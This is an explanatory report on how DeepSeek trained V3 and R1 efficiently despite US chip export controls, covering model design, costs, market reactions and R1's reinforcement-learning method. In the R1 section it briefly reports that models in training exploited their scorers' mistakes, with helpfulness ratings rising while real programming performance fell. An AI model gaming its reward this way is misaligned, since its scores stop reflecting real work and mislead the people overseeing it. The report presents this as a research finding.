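# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as evidence of how fast a follower can catch up in AI

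## What DeepSeek released and why it was taken as a test

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best models that American companies then offered, and DeepSeek reported a training cost far below what its American rivals had spent. At the time, the United States government barred Chinese firms from buying the most advanced AI chips.

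People in the field call the most capable models at a given date the frontier. For some years a handful of American companies had built those models, and nobody knew exactly how far behind everyone else was. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024, in an interview that appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that people in China often put the gap at one or two years. Six months later many observers drew the much bolder conclusion from V3 and R1 that a leader, the first developer to reach a given level of capability, stays ahead of its followers for only months. Researchers, investors and governments have argued about that conclusion ever since.

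### The company and its chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and that ChinaTalk ranks among the top four of its kind in China. Liang, who studied AI at Zhejiang University, co-founded the fund in 2015. According to Fortune (2025), his team began in 2019 to build computing systems around Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI training because they do many simple calculations at once. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), from the Chinese business outlet Waves, reports that the first machine had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan, and that a second, two years later, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan. Another Fortune profile (2025), which draws on the Financial Times, says Liang bought thousands of GPUs in 2021 as a side project. One of his business partners recalled that nobody took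 the plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously.

The purchase looked wiser after Washington cut off the supply in October 2022. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research group for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In July it turned the group into a separate company, DeepSeek, which it funded entirely. Liang said in the 2024 interview that money had never held the company back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It is uncertain how many chips DeepSeek could use by then. ChinaTalk's editors cited a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, five times the number of older A100s the company had acknowledged.

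DeepSeek was no newcomer when the wider public discovered it. In May 2024 its model V2 cost users 1 yuan per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their own prices in response. The releases that matter most here came in quick succession over the following winter:

- 20 November 2024: R1-Lite, a preview of a reasoning model
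- 26 December 2024: V3
- 15 January 2025: the DeepSeek app
- 20 January 2025: R1

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists six updates during the rest of 2025: V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2. A benchmark score for "V3" or "R1" from late 2025 may therefore come from a better model than the one that first drew attention.

### How such models come about

A language model estimates which token comes next, given the text so far. The estimate depends on adjustable numbers in the model called parameters, or weights. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, which greatly reduces the calculation needed.

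Training sets a model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A pre-trained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers next train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

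These later stages were tiny for V3 but central to R1. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) explain in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a paper from the Alan Turing Institute, that DeepSeek's team started with V3 and tried to improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model wrote increasingly long chains of intermediate steps, and began to go back over them and try other approaches. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model of this sort, in September 2024 without publishing the method.

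Compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 chips for 2.664 million GPU-hours, which comes to about 54 days. Later stages of training brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek multiplied that total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million, which leaves out the cost of all the research before the final run.

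Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a weaker model gain much of a stronger one's skill without repeating the work that produced it. DeepSeek openly distilled its own models. It improved V3 with outputs from an early model of the R1 series, and it released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. A company can also distill a rival's model, and on 29 January 2025 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

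DeepSeek released both models with open weights, meaning that it published their parameters. Anyone with enough chips can run them, study them or train them further. DeepSeek put R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, and expressly allowed others to distil from it (DeepSeek, 2025). It did not publish the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their best models private and sold access over the internet.

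### The chip rules up to January 2025

The American restrictions are export controls, legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls the October 2022 rule a decisive shift because it targeted the computing power behind advanced AI, while earlier measures had targeted particular firms. However, the rule applied only above certain thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips that fell below them.

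| Date | What happened | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bars sales to China of chips above set limits | No more A100s, and no access to the new H100 |
| 2023 | Nvidia brings out the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, to comply | H800 legal to buy |
| October 2023 | The United States tightens the limits to cover the H800 | No more H800s |
| 2024 to January 2025 | Nvidia sells the H20, with far less computing power | H20 still legal to buy |

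Slow links between chips hamper training because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly to train a single model. DeepSeek still trained V3 and R1, its models from the winter of 2024, on H800s. Chinese companies could legally buy that chip for some months of 2023, before Washington restricted its sale, and the new rule did not require them to stop using the ones they had.

### The last week of January

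Specialists noticed V3 at once. When the report came out, the programmer Simon Willison concluded in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, could now be trained for less than $6 million. He pointed out that Meta had used eleven times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on about the same amount of text.

Stock markets did not react until a month later. By 27 January 2025 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Mercer and colleagues found it at the top of the British and Chinese charts as well. That Monday, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. The cost figure had been public since December, so it alone cannot explain the timing. R1, the app and a week of commentary had brought the figure to people who did not read technical reports.

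What were investors reacting to? A later episode helps with the answer. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the frontier. An economist at the Bank of Italy, Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices around the two releases:

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
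|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 it was chipmakers. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Taboga thinks investors concluded from the low prices and low training cost that AI companies would need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. Moonshot offered a much smaller discount, charging $3 and $15 for K3, roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors learned in July 2026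 that one more supplier had arrived near the top of the market. This hurt the other Chinese developers most, because they sold much the same thing and had little other business.

Taboga cautions against reading too much into this comparison. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already adjusting and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. He does not try to isolate how much of each fall the model caused. Two episodes are also too few to settle the matter, and investors who had lived through R1 may have been harder to surprise.

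Even at face value, the fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence about how long a leader stays ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in January 2025, so no share price showed what investors thought of their lead. Among the listed American companies with large AI laboratories, Alphabet lost 4.2% and Meta gained 1.9%, so the evidence there is mixed. Investors who sold Nvidia were betting on weaker demand for chips, but its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga puts this down to the Jevons paradox, the tendency of people to use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American laboratories' share of that traffic,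 counting only their closed models, fell from 64% to 23%, but the number of tokens they handled grew nearly fortyfold.

### Three claims in one

Mercer and colleagues, writing about two weeks after R1 came out, put into a single sentence of their abstract what a great many commentators were then saying: that R1 could compete with OpenAI's models, that it had cost a fraction as much to develop, and that DeepSeek had managed it despite the American export ban. That sentence joins three separate claims:

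1. DeepSeek had matched the frontier.
2. It had done so for about a twentieth of the cost.
3. It had done so in spite of the export controls.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and they bear on different questions.

Whether DeepSeek had matched the frontier depends on its lag, the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level. Estimates of that lag depend on which models are compared and when they were released. DeepSeek's researchers compared V3 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, and the company announced R1 as the equal of o1, which had been available in preview since September. Even if DeepSeek matched these models, it trailed OpenAI by the months between their releases and its own. People outside the American companies also could not measure the models those companies had built but not yet released.

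If a few million dollars really buys a model near the frontier, then hundreds of companies and some universities could afford one, and a leader would have to reckon with all of them. But how small a fraction of a rival's cost V3 represents depends on the rival chosen. Stanford University's AI Index, which Taboga cites, estimated the compute for GPT-4 at $79 million, for Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million and for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $192 million. DeepSeek's own figure for V3 is between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth of these, and Mercer and colleagues wrote of a fiftieth. A twentieth is a reasonable middle of this loose range. Some of the difference is due to timing, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and methods had improved for everybody by the end of 2024. The comparison with Llama also favors V3 because Llama's design, as Liang had told Waves, was two generations behind the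 international frontier in training efficiency and running cost.

The question about the export controls is whether a government can lengthen its country's lead in AI by withholding hardware. DeepSeek succeeded despite them, but that doesn't show what it would have built if it could have bought as many H100s as it wanted. Its chief executive said the chip shortage was his main problem.

Liang told Waves that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI could not prevent others from catching up. Later in the same conversation, however, he said that technology has no secrets "but replication requires time and cost". People looked to V3 and R1 for evidence of how much time it requires. Investors need to know whether a company that spends billions to get somewhere first will stay ahead long enough to earn the money back, and governments need to know whether chip controls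 achieve anything.

How fast a follower can catch up matters most to people who worry about what a very powerful AI system might do. Many proposals for handling such a system safely assume that whoever builds it first will have a period without competitors in which to test it, fix its faults, prepare defences and perhaps agree on rules with other states. A developer with a one-year lead could hold back a worrying system for six months of tests and still release it first. If the lead were only three months, a follower could release a comparable system before those tests were finished, and if it published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run that system.

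## How V3 was trained efficiently on restricted chips

A developer improves compute efficiency when it reaches the same capability with less calculation, memory or communication between chips. Any of the three can slow a training run. A GPU that can do a thousand trillion operations a second sits idle while it waits for data from its own memory or another chip.

DeepSeek's particular problem was communication between chips. The H800 matched the H100's computing power, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, but Nvidia had slowed its links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that the links between the eight chips in a server carry 400 gigabytes per second on an H800, compared with 900 on an H100.

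V3's designers worked on all three resources, and some of their choices saved one at the expense of another:

| Technique | Calculation | Memory | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About a tenth per token, against a large conventional model | More, because the chips must hold every expert | More |
| Multi-head latent attention | Little change | Far less when the model runs | Little change |
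| Multi-token prediction | A better model for slightly more work | Slightly more | Little change |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Faster operations | Half for the numbers it covers | Half for some of the traffic |
| Node-limited routing | No change | No change | Less traffic between servers |
| DualPipe | Less idle time | Slightly more | Same traffic, less waiting |

### Using a few experts for each token

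V3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which passes through 61 layers and is changed by each one. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds information from the tokens that came before. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks contain most of the model's parameters. In a conventional or "dense" model, processing a token uses every parameter.

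A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and any specialisms they have emerge in training. In every layer after the first three, V3 sends each token to one shared expert and to eight of 256 others. As a result, it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

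Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. V3 has more parameters than Llama but needs about a tenth of the computation per token. The saving also applies when running the model. Zhao and colleagues report that one open-source program runs the full V3 model at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a single consumer graphics card.

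The model needs a rule for sending tokens to experts. V3's rule, which DeepSeek sets out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, has four steps. Here *u* is the token's list of numbers when it reaches the experts, and *e* is a list that the model has learned for each expert:

1. Score each expert: *score* = sigmoid(*u* · *e*). The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.
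2. Add a bias *b* to each expert's score, and choose the eight experts with the highest *score* + *b*.
3. Give each chosen expert a weight: its *score*, without the bias, divided by the sum of the chosen experts' scores.
4. Add up: output = *u* + the shared expert's result + each chosen expert's result times its weight.

The bias keeps the experts evenly loaded. Without it, an expert that happens to do well early attracts more tokens, learns more from them and attracts still more. Experts sit on different chips, and all the chips have to finish a step before the next one starts. If one expert receives three times the average number of tokens, the other chips have to wait for its chip.

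The usual remedy was to add a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training reduces, but that penalty pulls the parameters away from the values that best predict text. DeepSeek instead adjusts the biases after each training step, lowering an overloaded expert's bias by 0.001 and raising an underloaded expert's bias by the same amount. The bias affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much their results count.

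In a toy version with four experts, A to D, each token goes to two. One token's scores are 0.70, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.30, so with no bias it would go to A and B. Suppose B has been overloaded for the last 30 steps and C underloaded. B's bias is now −0.03 and C's is +0.03, while A's and D's have gone up and down and are back at zero. The adjusted scores are 0.70, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.30, so the token goes to A and C. Their outputs are weighted by the original scores, which gives A a weight of 0.70 ÷ 1.28 = 0.55 and C a weight of 0.58 ÷ 1.28 = 0.45. C's original score was only slightly lower than B's, and B's chip has one token fewer to process.

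DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", although it kept a very weak version of the old penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within any single piece of text.

### Storing less about earlier tokens

Attention requires a lot of memory when a model generates text. For each token, the model computes a query for finding relevant earlier tokens, a key for matching against later queries, and a value containing the information to pass on. To produce the next token, the model compares the newest query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and combines their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Recomputing the old keys and values each time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a cache. The cache grows with every token, and in a long conversation the chip spends most of its time reading it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that models' memory needs have grown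 by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory has grown by less than 50%.

Attention runs in parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values. V3 has 128 heads of 128 numbers each, so ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per layer for each token. Llama and Qwen reduce this by letting groups of heads share one set of keys and values, a method that Google researchers published in 2023. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values together. With *h* as the token's 7,168 numbers, the method in simplified form is:

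- compress: *c* = *D* × *h*, which leaves 512 numbers
- rebuild the keys when needed: *k* = *K* × *c*
- rebuild the values when needed: *v* = *V* × *c*

*D*, *K* and *V* are grids of numbers that the model learns along with its other weights, so training finds a compression that keeps the information attention uses. For each token, the cache holds only *c* and a 64-number key that carries the token's position in the text, so V3 stores 576 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that makes about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers in each of its 126 layers, or about 516 kilobytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes, while Llama needs about 52, which is most of the memory on an H800.

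This technique makes the model cheaper to run, which helps explain how DeepSeek could undercut its competitors' prices so sharply in 2024. It did little for V3's training run, because a model in pre-training processes whole passages at once and does not need a cache. But it matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of answers. Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck in that kind of training.

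### Predicting two tokens ahead

During pre-training, V3 predicts the next token and, through an extra one-layer module, the token after it. DeepSeek adds the module's prediction error to the main error at a smaller weight, 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. The model can then learn more from the same text, since predicting well two tokens ahead requires some sense of where the sentence is going.

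DeepSeek can discard the extra module after training or use it to generate text faster. When used this way, the module proposes a second token at each step and the main model checks it. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepts 80% to 90% of the proposals. Each step therefore yields 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average, consistent with the 1.8-fold speedup they measured, but a server can handle slightly fewer users.

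DeepSeek tested the expert bias and multi-token prediction in ablations, experiments in which researchers train the same model with and without one component. It did this at two sizes, about 16 billion and 229 billion parameters. These are results for the larger model, as percentages of questions answered correctly except for DROP, which gives part marks:

| Test | Load penalty only | With the bias | Without two-token prediction | With two-token prediction |
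|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 66.7 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| DROP (reading) | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.2 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 37.2 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

Most scores rose, but the gains are modest and some may be chance. The largest were on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so they amount to ten more correct answers with the bias and 15 more with two-token prediction. Scores on MMLU, a much larger test, fell by about a point in both comparisons. Graphcore Research's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports*, a review from a British chip designer, puts the average benefit of the bias at about 1.5%. The ablations show that both techniques are worth having, but not how much more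 compute DeepSeek would have needed to get the same improvement without them. The techniques cannot account for most of V3's advantage over older models.

### Calculating in eight bits

Most developers trained language models using numbers stored in 16 bits. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of V3's calculations, which halves the memory for those numbers and lets the chip do more multiplications per second. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts the speedup at less than double.

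Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so rounding errors are much larger. DeepSeek's engineers worried about two sources of error. The first is the range of the numbers. Software usually multiplies a whole grid of numbers by one scale factor so that the largest fits into the format, but then a single very large number causes many small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each block of 128 by 128 parameters, and for each run of 128 of the values that pass between layers, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own block or run.

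The other problem is that rounding errors build up during addition. Multiplying two grids means adding up long series of products, and the fast arithmetic units on chips of the H800's generation keep only 13 bits of the fraction as they add. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sums to more precise 32-bit storage at regular intervals. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring of experts, in higher precision.

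Before relying on 8-bit training, DeepSeek compared it with 16-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. They say DeepSeek tested every technique in V3 extensively on small models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then included all the techniques in one full training run. A full-size ablation of each technique would have cost too much.

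DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers to send data between chips to the experts, which halved the volume of that data. The experts' results were sent back in 16 bits because lower precision hurt accuracy. Zhao and colleagues designed a format that stored logarithms, and it beat the ordinary 8-bit formats in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. They dropped it because converting numbers into and out of the format could add 50% to 100% to the time of each exchange.

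### Keeping 2,048 chips busy

Mixture of experts reduces calculation but requires more communication between chips. A token's eight experts may be on eight different chips, and the token's numbers have to travel to all of them and back in nearly every layer. DeepSeek's design therefore relied heavily on communication bandwidth, which its chips were short of.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much network speed limits the running model. In their example, a chip processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token has about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Moving the resulting 6 megabytes or so per layer takes 121 microseconds over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second. Even with perfect overlap between communication and calculation, the 61 layers need nearly 15 milliseconds per token, so no user could receive more than 67 tokens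 a second. With Nvidia's later GB200 system, whose links are 18 times as fast, the theoretical limit is about 1,200.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic by limiting which experts each token could use. Its servers hold eight chips each. The links inside a server carry about 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, while each chip's connection to the other servers carries 50. DeepSeek split the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on its own server, and let each token use experts from at most four groups. A token that needs two experts on the same server crosses the slow network once, and the fast links inside the server then copy it to the second expert. Each token therefore crosses the slow network at most four times instead of up to eight. The drawback is that a token sometimes can't use one of its best experts because that expert is in a fifth group.

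DeepSeek overlapped the remaining traffic between chips with calculation. Training involves a forward pass, which computes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Developers often divide a model's layers among groups of chips, as on an assembly line, and on a simple line the chips at one end sit idle while the others finish. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, shortens these gaps by feeding in batches of text from both ends. It also pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. It splits each pass into computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts, and collecting their results, so that chips can calculate for one batch while sending or collecting data for the other.

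Suppose a layer needs 10 milliseconds of calculation and 6 of communication, or 16 in total if one follows the other. Two batches run in sequence would take 32 milliseconds to get through the layer. If they alternate, so that one batch's calculation overlaps with the other's communication, they take little more than 20. This works only while communication takes no longer than calculation, so DeepSeek also had to reduce communication.

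To overlap communication with computation, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for moving data and programmed them at a level below Nvidia's usual tools. About 15% of the units did no model arithmetic as a result. Zhao and colleagues ask chip designers for a dedicated communication processor, which would free those units.

Even with the communication hidden, the chips did not work at full speed. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an independent analysis by a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that V3's training achieved about 23% of the chips' theoretical maximum in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed a version of the H800 that fits into an ordinary server slot. DeepSeek used the faster version, according to Zhao and colleagues, and on that chip the share would be nearer 17%.

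### What the slower links changed

Most of these techniques would have been worth using on H100s too. Mixture of experts, latent attention, two-token prediction and 8-bit arithmetic reduce work or storage on any chip. The limit of four servers per token would arguably help more on an H100, because its internal links are about nine times as fast as its network connection, compared with about four times on the H800. DualPipe would have less waiting to hide on an H100, but some would remain because of the links between servers, which the American rules did not slow.

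DeepSeek's clearest response to the H800's slower links was to avoid tensor parallelism when training V3. Developers with fast links often use this method, which splits the arithmetic of a single layer across several chips. The chips then have to combine their partial results in every layer, which was inefficient over the H800's reduced links, though DeepSeek sometimes uses the method when running the model. The company also gave each server eight fast network connections, one per chip, to make up for the weaker links inside it. Lambert likewise reads the hand-written communication code as a way around the slower links.

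Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many GPU-hours to train as V3, and a factor of about ten in that gap comes from Llama's greater calculation per token. Each of DeepSeek's H800s therefore did perhaps 10% to 20% more useful calculation per hour than each of Meta's H100s, if both companies counted their hours in the same way. One might have expected a larger difference, because V3 used mostly 8-bit arithmetic and Llama used 16-bit. DeepSeek's work on arithmetic and communication brought a restricted chip roughly level with an unrestricted one, but most of the saving came from the model's design, which required much less calculation.

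The chip rules limited the size of the system as well as the speed of its parts. DeepSeek designed a network with eight separate planes, one for each chip in a server, so that two levels of switches could connect up to 16,384 chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this design costs about $4,400 per chip, compared with roughly $7,500 for the usual three levels. They write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to installing just over two thousand chips.

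### What was new, and who took it up

DeepSeek had built the two largest parts of V3's design, its mixture of experts and its latent attention, before the winter of 2024. Researchers had described mixtures of experts in 1991, and Google had applied them to large language models in 2017. DeepSeek's contribution, in a January 2024 paper, was to combine many small experts with a shared one. V2 followed in May with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active for each token, and introduced latent attention. The company published its load-balancing method in August, as The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* notes. *The DeepSeek Series*, an overview on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, traces the aim of building ever larger models at the lowest possible cost through four of the company's papers.

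Other parts of the method came from outside DeepSeek. Researchers at Meta had published multi-token prediction earlier in 2024. Nvidia's chips had supported 8-bit training for some time, although Zhao and colleagues say no open model of this size had used it before V3. DualPipe builds on a schedule that researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore had published in 2023. DeepSeek added the pairing of forward and backward passes and the fine-grained 8-bit scheme, then got all of these techniques to work together in one training run.

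Graphcore Research thinks the new techniques in the V3 report are too minor to explain the tenfold improvement that alarmed investors, and attributes it to DeepSeek successfully scaling up V2's experts and attention. Epoch AI similarly credits algorithmic progress for V3's lead over Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute and scored much lower, since the Llama model lacks many of V3's design features. If they are right, V3 came from at least a year of published work that anyone reading DeepSeek's papers could have followed.

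Others could copy V3 faster than DeepSeek had developed it, because the company published the weights and design and later released its code for 8-bit multiplication, communication between experts, and overlapping communication with computation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, also uses latent attention and many small experts, with 384 per layer. It has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025, has a similar design.

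Other developers adopted only some of the ideas. Sebastian Raschka, who surveys the designs of open models, singles out latent attention and mixture of experts as the two features that distinguish V3 from many others. Mixture of experts spread much further than latent attention. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss all used it in 2025. Meta also trained Llama 4 in 8 bits. But Qwen3 and gpt-oss kept the older method of sharing keys and values between heads. Since mixture of experts was already well known, its spread does not show how much these companies learned from DeepSeek. Kimi K2's use of latent attention is better evidence, because DeepSeek invented that method.

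DeepSeek has since changed the design. V4 still sends each token to a few experts but scores the experts with a different function, according to the online primer *DeepSeek V4*. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka also lists a new form of compressed attention among V4's changes.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted from V3, or whether they needed to adopt anything. They do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot check whether they already had an equivalent of latent attention or 8-bit training when V3 appeared. V3 was clearly more efficient than Llama, whose design Meta published, but its advantage over the closed models of the same date could be much smaller.

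## How R1 reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in four months

OpenAI kept the design of its reasoning model o1 secret but published what o1 could do, so rivals knew what they had to match. Replicating the method here means reaching a result already known to be possible, without instructions for getting there.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own model, R1-Lite, 69 days later. It released R1, with a description of its training, 130 days after OpenAI's preview.

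### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave several useful hints about the method. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before its answer. Scores rose smoothly with more of this training and with more computing time per answer. OpenAI also printed the preview model's working on a few difficult problems, but it did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the way it scored answers. In ChatGPT it showed users only a summary of the working, and it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full version.

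Rivals still had to choose among several plausible methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that DeepSeek published with the model and later revised, describes two that its researchers tried and dropped:

- **Rewarding each step.** A second model scores every step of the working as well as the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was right. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.
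- **Tree search.** The model explores many partial solutions and follows the promising ones, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in Go. Text allows far more continuations at each point than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough judge of half-finished answers.

DeepSeek adds that its failures do not prove these approaches unworkable.

Some of the work behind R1 was done before the 130 days began. DeepSeek's researchers had published the algorithm they used for R1 earlier in 2024, and the company had already used it on V2. The paper also mentions experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, and seems to date them to before o1's launch. The 130 days also leave out part of OpenAI's head start, since by September it already had a fuller version of o1 that scored 74.4% on a mathematics test where the preview scored 44.6%.

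### Learning from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, which had only been pre-trained. It did this without showing the model any worked human examples. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second, in marked sections.

A program then checked the answers. For mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and for programming it ran the code against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for following the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. It also avoided using a neural network to score reasoning. When it trained a model against a network that rated helpfulness, the ratings went up while performance on programming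 contests went down.

The algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage *A* measures how it did compared with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the answer's own reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the following quantity, *J*, as large as possible:

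*J* = average of [ min( *ρ* × *A*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* ) − *β* × *D* ]

- *ρ* is the probability that the adjusted model gives this answer, divided by the probability before the adjustment.
- "clip" keeps *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so that no single answer can change the model too much at once.
- *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets how heavily the drift counts.

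Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Take *ε* as 0.2 and ignore the drift term. After an adjustment, the sum might look like this:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | *ρ* | Contribution to *J* |
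|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.73 | 1.3 | 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | 0.9 × −0.58 = −0.52 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | 0.8 × −0.58 = −0.46 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 1.0 | 1.0 × −0.58 = −0.58 |

The average is 0.13, up from zero before the adjustment, when every *ρ* was 1, so the change was an improvement. The first answer became 30% more likely, but clipping limits the counted increase to 20%. It also limits the counted decrease for the third answer to 20%.

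The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore helped mostly by requiring less computing and less trial and error, which matters a good deal to a company short of chips.

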